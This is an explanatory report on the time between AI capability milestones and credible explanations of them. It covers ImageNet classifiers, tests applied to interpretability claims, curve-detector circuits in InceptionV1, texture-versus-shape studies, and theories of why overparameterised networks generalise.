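# How long explanations of AI systems have lagged behind their capabilities

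## What counts as a milestone, an explanation and a lag

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models, have repeatedly reached a new level of performance before anyone could explain how they did it. The explanations came later and in pieces, and some are still missing. Interpretability research tries to supply them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Measuring that gap in years requires a rule for which results mark its start and which explanations mark its end.

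### Why the weights are not an explanation

Almost all of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is one long calculation assembled from many small ones. The small ones, the neurons, stand in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies every one by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes on the result, commonly with zero in place of any negative sum:

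output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer of an image classifier takes in numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each later layer takes in the outputs of earlier layers (their "activations"), and the last layer produces a score for every label the classifier can give, such as "dog".

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Developers therefore design the training process but don't choose the weights themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

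This ignorance is odd, because the builders have complete access to what they built. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that people understand the hardware such models run on, can write down the software as a series of matrix multiplications, and chose the training objective, yet still fail to predict much of what the models can do. With enough patience, someone could work through the dog classifier's arithmetic on paper and get the right score for any photograph. They still wouldn't know which property of the photograph had mattered, or what the score would be for a kind of photograph nobody had tried. A single weight means nothing until one knows what the neurons it connects respond to. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, repeat the usual comparison with a compiled computer program, where every instruction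 is there to read but the reader still has to work out what the program does.

### Four kinds of explanation

People who ask how a classifier recognises dogs may want different kinds of explanation. One kind is behavioural, and describes which inputs or cues the outputs depend on without referring to the network's internals. In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They placed a simple classifier on top of a layer of Google's Inception image network and trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

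The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without and then with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that a given method identifies as influencing the output. Before seeing the maps, 12 students mentioned snow or background as a possible cue; afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The maps helped here, but they can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that different saliency methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters even though they are meant to explain that network.

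A representational explanation describes what information is present inside the network, and where. The standard tool is the probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activity. To find out whether a middle layer of the dog classifier carries the direction in which a dog is facing, researchers record that layer's activations for many photographs and train a probe to sort them into left and right. If the probe sorts new photographs correctly, the layer contains that information. But Davies and Khakzar explain that an expressive enough probe can memorise the answers whatever network it is applied to, which is one reason many researchers keep their probes very simple. Information can also be present without the network using it, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes as a mismatch between what researchers measured and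 what they claimed.

Mechanistic explanations go further and give the steps by which the network's parts compute its output. The dog classifier has a real counterpart in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories including over a hundred breeds of dog. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced part of this network's route from pixels to dog. It described the network in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the circuit for dog heads, two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, which sharpens the contrast, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training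 had produced this structure, since the network could have relied on eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

A training explanation is an account of why training produces a network that works, including on photographs it has never processed. Someone could map every circuit in the dog classifier and still not know why adjusting weights to fit one set of photographs yields those circuits instead of a table of memorised answers. Likewise, a theory that correctly predicts when training will succeed may not explain how the network recognises dog heads.

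### Marr's levels

Researchers who study the brain draw similar distinctions. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that one has to analyse an information-processing system at three levels: the computation (what problem it solves, and why), the representations and algorithm (how it encodes the problem and by what procedure it solves it), and the implementation (the physical parts that carry out the procedure). *Blueprints of the Mind*, a University of Basel article, quotes his comparison that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, when one needs aerodynamics to make sense of feathers. Marr's scheme grew out of an earlier memo he wrote with Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which listed four nearly independent levels.

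The four kinds of explanation do not all fit the scheme equally well. Behavioural explanations concern the computation, and can correct the builders' idea of it. In the husky experiment, for example, a classifier labelled a wolf detector was in fact detecting snow. Representational and mechanistic explanations share the middle level, much as Davies and Khakzar divide interpretability into the study of what networks represent and what operations they perform. But a circuit consists of particular neurons and weights, so an account of one also partly describes the implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that explanations of them may have components at both levels.

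Marr's three levels do not include training. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called this a surprising omission and proposed adding learning above the computational level, and evolution above learning. He reasoned that someone who knows how to make a machine learn a task can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using, and wrote that some researchers would argue this is explanation enough. A colleague, Keith Nishihara, replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it belongs beside the old levels. Nishihara's arrangement is safer for dating explanations, because progress on learning then does not count as answering the other questions. Davies and Khakzar make the same separation when they discuss an earlier attempt to apply Marr's levels to deep Q-networks, a type of game-playing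 program. They say that describing the learning algorithm does not settle what the trained network represents or computes.

### Tests of credibility

Explanations are easy to propose, so this report dates only credible ones, meaning those that have passed a test they could have failed and that nobody has since overturned. Some tests would catch many more wrong explanations than others.

The weakest evidence for an explanation is that it fits known cases. Someone collects the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, finds dog heads in all of them, and names it a dog-head neuron. But a neuron that responds to a certain texture of fur might have produced the same collection. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks evidence on a ladder, from association through intervention to counterfactual claims about what would have happened otherwise. It puts automatically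 written descriptions of features on the bottom rung. Such a description can separate the contexts that activate a feature from those that do not, but it does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

Predicting new behaviour is harder, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs". For the dog-head neuron, Olah and colleagues suggest generating synthetic dog heads from a three-dimensional model and checking how the neuron responds to them at different angles.

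Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder still. An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's input or internals, made to test what causes its output. Pasting snow behind a husky changes the input, while editing weights changes the internals. Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what such an edit to the weights will do. If their account of dog heads is right, cutting the left-facing pathway should weaken the later neurons' response to left-facing heads and leave their response to right-facing heads mostly intact. It would not necessarily eliminate the first response or leave the second unchanged, because they also found more direct connections that bypass both pathways.

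Rebuilding the part by hand is an even stricter test. The researcher sets the weights from the explanation alone and checks whether the replacement behaves like the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for neurons that detect curves. A vague explanation cannot pass, because the researcher must use it to set every weight.

An explanation can survive all of this and still cover a sliver of the network. The most demanding test is therefore whether it accounts for most of the network's performance. Barez and colleagues give several measures of this completeness. One applies to explanations that can reconstruct a component's activations. It compares the network's loss, its average error, under three conditions:

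loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_removed) / (L_original − L_removed)

Suppose the intact network has a loss of 2.0, removing the component raises it to 6.0, and replacing the component with the reconstruction gives a loss of 2.4. The explanation then recovers (2.4 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0), or 90 per cent, of the component's contribution. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their own method gave up this kind of coverage, because statements about circuits are rigorous partly by being much smaller in scope than statements about a whole model.

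### High scores for wrong mechanisms

Even the stricter tests can let through a wrong explanation, or several at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. It computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and had two inner layers of three neurons each. They found 85 sub-networks that gave the right answer with everything else removed. For each sub-network, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

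They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be running. The causal test required that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons have the same effect on the output. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, in 159 different placements. Larger networks had more circuit readings, with the median rising from 38 for two neurons in each inner layer to 910,000 for five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates.

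People disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation that supports prediction and control need not be the only one. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. Their experiments used toy networks, and large models may allow fewer rival explanations, but they reply that someone would have to show this, which seems fair. Their result means that passing the tests does not establish that a circuit is the only explanation.

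Scoring a circuit is a separate difficulty. Researchers usually keep the circuit's connections, replace the signals everywhere else in the network with stand-ins (activations from another prompt, averages or zeros), and measure how closely the output matches that of the intact model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, found by four automated methods in language models, and checked which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's behaviour on fresh prompts. When the stand-ins were activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. In some test models, where the true mechanism was known in advance, a worse circuit outscored the real one. The suspected cause is that the stand-ins disturb the inputs the circuit depends on. When the team restored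 some of the original signals in 100 selected failures, 96 of the rankings became correct.

The damage in those pairs was mostly slight, with an average loss of under two percentage points of performance. But in a related experiment on a task about comparing years, which used edited versions of a published circuit and zeros as replacement values, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Geng and colleagues also judged circuits by behaviour, so a circuit that did well on their test could still have been the wrong mechanism. The record of an explanation should therefore include the test it passed as well as the date.

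### The dating rule

A capability milestone is a dated public result in which an AI system first does something notable that earlier systems could not. The lag is the time from that result to the first credible explanation of a stated kind:

lag = date of the explanation − date of the milestone

Explanations are hard to date because each can have up to three dates: when someone proposes it, when it passes its first serious test, and when later work revises it. These dates can be far apart. Olah and colleagues presented their ideas about the dog-head circuit in a talk in 2019 and published their account on 10 March 2020, so the proposal dates from 2019 or 2020. In that account, they wrote that they planned to return to the circuit and test their theory by editing the weights. This report measures each lag up to the first serious test the explanation passes, because using the proposal date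 would make every lag look shorter and reward whoever guesses first.

Revising an explanation need not change its date. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network, similar to a language model, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and analyses of such networks then disagreed about what the circuits were doing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributed much of the confusion to comparisons made at different levels of abstraction, and argued that the different circuits all carry out one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This refines the earlier findings about particular circuits, which can still be correct. If the later work had shown an earlier account to be false, that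 account's date would no longer count, and the lag would be treated as ongoing.

Standards for what counts as an explanation also change. Poggio remarks that in the first decades of molecular biology, identifying the gene responsible for a disease was a perfectly acceptable "understanding", and that it no longer is. A lag from 2014 can be compared with one from 2026 only if both explanations are held to the same test, rather than each to the standards of its own year.

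One system can therefore have several lags, depending on the kind of explanation. An engineer might discover within a week that a dog classifier depends on snow. A year later, researchers might use a probe to find where the classifier represents the direction a dog is facing. Finding the circuit might take five years, and a satisfactory theory of the training might take longer still. The lag also depends on how much of the system is explained, since an explanation of how the classifier detects dog heads doesn't explain the whole classifier. Saying that researchers "understood" a system after so many years is nearly meaningless without specifying the kind of explanation and the part of the system it covers.

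A milestone with no credible explanation of the stated kind is an open case, and only its minimum lag is known. A system announced in December 2024 whose mechanism remained unexplained in December 2026 has a mechanistic lag of at least two years. The lag may never end if, as some researchers suspect, parts of what networks compute have no faithful description in human language. Leaving open cases out of an average would exclude the slowest explanations and make the average lag look too short. Statisticians have methods for avoiding this.

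## ImageNet networks: from the 2012 result to hand-built curve detectors

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Starting in 2010, its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million of them and sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the percentage of test photographs for which a program's five best guesses did not include the right label. In October 2012, the winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent and the runner-up 26.2 per cent. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the winner, a neural network that soon became known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and the winning score came from averaging the predictions of seven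 such networks.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in the image. At each position, it performs the calculation of an ordinary neuron on the values under the filter:

output(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(s·i + u, s·j + v, c))

Here u and v run over the rows and columns of the filter, c runs over the three colours (or, in later layers, over the outputs of the previous layer's filters), and s is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For example, a 3×3-pixel filter on a greyscale image might have weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over an edge with black (0) in the left column and white (1) in the other two, the output is 3. If the left column is white and the others are black, the sum is −3 and the output is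 0. This filter detects vertical edges from dark on the left to light on the right. Researchers usually treat a filter and all its outputs as one neuron, or unit, but Krizhevsky and colleagues counted each position separately when they gave AlexNet's total as 650,000 neurons.

AlexNet's first layer was easy to understand from the start. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed pictures of its 96 filters in the paper that introduced the network, and most plainly show edges at various angles or blobs of colour. The weights can be read as pictures because they apply directly to pixels. Weights in deeper layers apply to the outputs of other units, so nobody could read them this way.

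### Pictures of what units respond to

Zeiler and Fergus visualized features beyond the first layer in November 2013, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained a close copy of AlexNet, picked a unit in a deeper layer and collected the photographs that activated it most. To find which part of each photograph activated the unit, they set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. The pictures showed corners and edges for the second layer, textures such as mesh for the third, dog faces and birds' legs for the fourth, and whole objects for the fifth.

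The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve the network. Many first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns and few to anything in between, and the second layer contained artefacts from moving the first filters four pixels at a time. They shrank those filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them two pixels at a time, and the new network's top-5 error was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a single AlexNet.

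In a simpler and more direct test of what the labels depended on, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the score for the right label at each position. The score dropped sharply when the square covered the object, which would not have happened if the network had relied on the background. They showed this for only a few photographs, and the test locates the useful information without identifying it. Still, it was an intervention that could have produced the opposite result, and it came about a year after the contest.

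It was much less clear whether individual units stood for anything. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also collected top photographs, but for random mixtures of a layer's units as well as for single units. The photographs for a random mixture seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit, so a set of similar-looking photographs was poor evidence that a unit had a role of its own.

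Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the researcher's eye with a measurement in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to roughly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent of its activations, enlarged the map of those activations to the size of the image, and compared it with the marked pixels for every concept:

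overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 4 per cent, which is a low threshold. If a unit's active region and the marked dogs each cover 1,000 pixels, the unit qualifies as a dog detector when the two regions share only 80 pixels, because 80 is 4.2 per cent of the 1,920 pixels they cover together.

By this measure, ResNet (2015) had the most interpretable units, followed by VGG (2014), GoogLeNet (2014) and AlexNet, so the more accurate networks did not have fewer units that matched human concepts. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, they found fewer matches, which partly answered Szegedy and colleagues. However, a match shows only that a unit and a concept are associated.

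Feature visualisation supplied some causal evidence. The method dates from at least 2009, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made it work well on GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, in *Feature Visualization* (2017). It starts with an image x of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation a:

new x = x + η · ∂a/∂x

The derivative gives the effect of each pixel on the activation, and η sets the size of the step. On its own, this procedure tends to produce fine noise that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognizable, so the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled the image between steps, which removed patterns that depended on exact pixel positions. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained that the method separates correlation from causation, since everything in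 the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire. For a dog-head unit, the image contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which is evidence against the unit responding only to fur. The image can't rule out a second kind of input that activates the unit less strongly.

### Adversarial examples and unreliable maps

The paper by Szegedy and colleagues is better known for its other result. They took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The changes were too small for people to notice, yet AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs, including one of a school bus, as ostriches. Networks with a different design or different training photographs also mislabelled many of the altered images. These images became known as adversarial examples, and they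 cast doubt on the idea, suggested by the pictures from the fifth layer, that the network recognised objects much as people do.

For several years, researchers commonly regarded adversarial examples as a flaw left over from training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested a different explanation. They slightly altered each training photograph so that a network would assign it a random wrong label, then gave it that label. A person would see dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it got about 63 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must contain patterns that also go with cats or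 frogs in ordinary photographs, even though people can't perceive these patterns and a slight change destroys them.

This explanation came about five and a half years after the phenomenon. It also implies that networks will be hard to describe in human terms, because part of their accuracy comes from patterns people have no words for. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is unsure whether such patterns should count as interpretable features.

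A more basic problem was that some saliency maps were insensitive to much of what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a trained network should change if the network's weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of an Inception network with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, and recomputed the maps after each step. Maps from some methods, such as the plain gradient, degraded as they should, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed even after the upper layers had become random. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the object's outlines, which a simple edge detector would also do without using the label.

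Guided backpropagation is closely related to the backward pass that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed both methods mathematically and concluded that they largely recover parts of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. This casts doubt on the sharpness and detail of the 2013 pictures, but not on the grey-square test, which did not use the backward pass.

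### Texture or shape

In November 2018, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, an experiment on which cues these convolutional neural networks (CNNs) use. They used a second program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted these cue-conflict images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time, VGG-16 17.2, GoogLeNet 31.2 and AlexNet 42.9. After training on photographs repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer helped predict the label, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

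The experiment does not imply that image networks recognise only texture, though many people came to believe this. AlexNet, for example, was close to an even split between shape and texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, distinguished how much shape information a network represents from how much that information contributes to its labels. They found that networks with better ImageNet scores were generally less biased towards texture, and that networks using attention in place of convolution were about as biased as ordinary ones. They traced the bias mostly to training, including how people crop and distort the training photographs.

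Burgert, Stoll and colleagues went further in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and disputed that the bias exists. They objected that the texture in the cue-conflict images often covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from every position. The texture also carried some outline and colour. And the human participants answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

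Their own experiment removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They altered 800 photographs in 16 categories by blurring away fine texture, removing the colour, or cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid destroys the overall shape of an object, and a six-by-six grid destroys the shapes of its parts too. They recorded how much of its accuracy each network kept, and ran the same test on 20 people.

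| | Texture reduced | Overall shape scrambled | Local shape scrambled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |

Judging by these figures, the older kind of network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. This fits an earlier finding by Brendel and Bethge (2019), whose network matched AlexNet's accuracy using only patches of 17 by 17 pixels.

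But the comparison between texture and shape is uneven, because the tests removed more shape than texture. By the researchers' measurements, their texture filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network that keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy with half the texture remaining might do much worse with none. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges. They also did not test AlexNet.

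The 2018 experiment still shows what networks do when shape and texture conflict, but there is serious doubt that it shows what they rely on in ordinary photographs. The explanation proposed in its place is too new and too uneven to count as settled. More than a decade after AlexNet, researchers still disagreed about which visible properties such networks use, even though this is supposed to be the easiest kind of explanation to get.

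### Finding and testing the curve detectors

The Circuits project, a series of articles by Olah and others at OpenAI, began in 2020, when some researchers assumed that meaningful neurons existed and others doubted it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the question for one small family of neurons in InceptionV1. Curves suited the purpose because nearly everyone already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw. The neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so the researchers could follow every connection back to the input.

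Olah had noticed the family of curve detectors in mid-2018. It consists of ten units in one layer, each responding to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a different angle. The researchers expected to understand them in a week, but it took months.

They began with feature visualisation, which produced curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for making its images differ from one another. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 patches of real photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Weak activations were far more common and came from a more mixed set of images. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total output.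 The team attributes much of the remainder to faint curves that Cammarata missed, and some patches do contain them, but the 55 per cent figure alone would not convince a sceptic.

The other tests were more controlled. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, its activation fell and the unit for the neighbouring angle became more active. They also drew artificial curves, varying the angle, radius, colour and background. The best of these activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour or lighting made little difference. Angular corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so these otherwise well-understood units show a small version of the adversarial problem.

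### Reading and rewriting the weights

These tests showed what the units respond to. To find out how the units detect curves, Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting the ten units to simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position. Between an early detector and a later one with the same preferred angle, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit activates when the early unit detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. If the early detector prefers the opposite angle, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the preferred angle, so someone who understands one of the ten units largely understands them all. The network builds the early detectors from lines in a similar way, and the lines from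 edges. This account is simplified. It merges two steps of the network into one and leaves out many small weights whose role nobody had worked out.

To check their explanation, the researchers wrote their own curve detectors, using a short Python program that set the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of detectors on artificial curves. The handmade ones approximated the originals across a range of angles and radii, but worked less well with varied colours and textures. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers can also replace the part of the network being imitated with handwritten weights like these. This is a stricter test than matching activations on artificial curves, because the later layers have to work with the substitute's output.

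The explanation has held up, with additions. The original study reported gaps in the range of angles that the ten units cover, and attributed them partly to other units that respond to curves at two angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to represent a model's internal activity using only a few active features at a time. They revealed more curve detectors, each spread across several units, that filled some of the gaps and that studying the network unit by unit had missed.

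This work covers very little of InceptionV1. In 2021, Olah put the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at 50,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent of the network's roughly seven million. Researchers had studied much more of the network in less depth. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. That was the team's own judgement, and very few of the 3,000 went through tests like those for the curve detectors. Some neurons did not fit a single description, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers were still re-examining InceptionV1's neurons in 2026.

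The talk also reported that removing a later-layer unit that detects right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the account of the dog-head circuit would predict. Even so, one of Olah's slides stated that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. Nanda points out that the curve circuit ends at a neuron, so it explains how the network detects a curve but not how the curve contributes to a label such as "teapot".

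### Whether this explains AlexNet

InceptionV1 won the ImageNet contest in 2014, two years after AlexNet, with a different design and far fewer parameters. The recorded lag in explaining AlexNet changes by years depending on whether InceptionV1's curve detectors count towards that explanation.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but described this evidence as anecdotal. To show that two networks share a circuit, they wrote, one would have to find matching features across several layers of both and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them, which they had not yet done. In the other studies, AlexNet had fewer units that matched human concepts than GoogLeNet did and chose shape over texture more often, which is another reason for caution. These differences are compatible with similar early layers, since the networks may diverge in later ones.

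The work on InceptionV1 probably explains a type of component that AlexNet also contains, but how AlexNet as a whole works remains unexplained.

| Kind of explanation | What it covers | First serious test | Lag after AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Which regions of a photograph matter | November 2013, grey squares | About 1 year |
| Behavioural | Whether shape or texture matters more | November 2018, cue-conflict images | About 6 years, now disputed |
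| Representational | Which concepts AlexNet's units match | April 2017, *Network Dissection* | About 4½ years |
| Mechanistic | Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | March 2020, handwritten weights | About 7½ years (5½ after InceptionV1) |
| Mechanistic | AlexNet as a whole | None | More than 14 years as of December 2026, open |

The curve detector entry uses the date of the first article to report the handwritten weights. The full account appeared in January 2021, and using that date would add ten months to the lag. None of these entries is a training explanation, including the one for the curve detectors, which formed even though InceptionV1's training rewarded only correct labels.

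## Why trained networks succeed on data they have not seen

A training explanation of AlexNet would have to account for its success on new photographs. A network generalises if it does about as well on new data as on the data it trained on. Researchers test this on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's error rate on those examples and its error rate on the training data. A program that stored its training photographs with their labels, and guessed at random on anything new, would make no errors on the training photographs but, with ten possible labels, would get about 90 per cent of new ones wrong.

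Classical statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the gap between training error and error on new data stays small. It considers every rule a learning method could produce, which for a neural network means every function that some setting of the weights can compute. The capacity of this collection is, roughly, how flexibly its rules can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central result, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971. If the capacity is finite and there are enough training examples, every rule in the collection will probably have nearly the same error on new data as in training, whatever the data are like. The lower the capacity, the stronger this guarantee.

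In curve fitting, a straight line that passes close to twenty points probably reflects a real trend, because most sets of twenty points don't lie close to any line. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass exactly through any twenty points, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a trend, and it may swing wildly between them. Textbooks therefore recommended a model with enough capacity to capture the pattern but too little to fit the noise.

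AlexNet had fifty times as many weights as training photographs. The theory did not rule out that such a network could generalise, but it gave no reason to expect it. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, low capacity is a condition for guaranteeing success, and a method can succeed without that guarantee. One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent, so its effective capacity is low despite its many weights.

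### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR-10, a small Inception network with about 1.6 million weights matched every training label, whether true or random. On new photographs, it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent, about chance level, after training on random ones. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a little longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted random labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with noise.

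The logic of the experiment is that nothing the two runs have in common can explain why only one of them generalised. This ruled out the usual measures of capacity. One of them, Rademacher complexity, directly measures how well a collection of rules can fit coin flips:

R = average over random σ of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · h(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1 for example xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is rule h's answer. If the collection contains a rule to match every possible set of labels, R is 1, its highest value, and the resulting limit on the test error is too loose to be informative. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when a single example is replaced, fails for a different reason. Its definition doesn't depend on the labels, so its value is the same for true labels and random ones.

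The other standard explanation was regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. The Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on new photographs when trained with weight decay and random cropping, and only about three points lower without them. Regularisation helps, but it cannot be the main reason the network generalises.

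The experiment ruled out explanations without supplying one, but Zhang and colleagues offered a lead from linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Take a model with two weights and a single training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 5. Any weights that satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). Training that starts from (0, 0) always changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so it ends at (2, 1). Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 5, compared with 25 and 6.25 for the other two. Nothing in the training objective favors small weights. They are a by-product of how the method searches, and researchers call this tendency an implicit bias.

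### Double descent, benign overfitting and the neural tangent kernel

Implicit bias helps explain double descent, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues popularized in 2019. As they enlarged a model, its test error fell and then rose, as textbooks predicted. The error peaked where the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A model at the peak has few ways to fit the data perfectly, and these tend to work badly on new data. Larger models have many perfect fits, and the implicit bias can favour a smoother one. Nakkiran and colleagues studied the same pattern in deep networks in 2020.

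Double descent explained why the textbook curve had misled people about large networks, but not why the smoother fit should be the right one for photographs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, more than twenty years before AlexNet.

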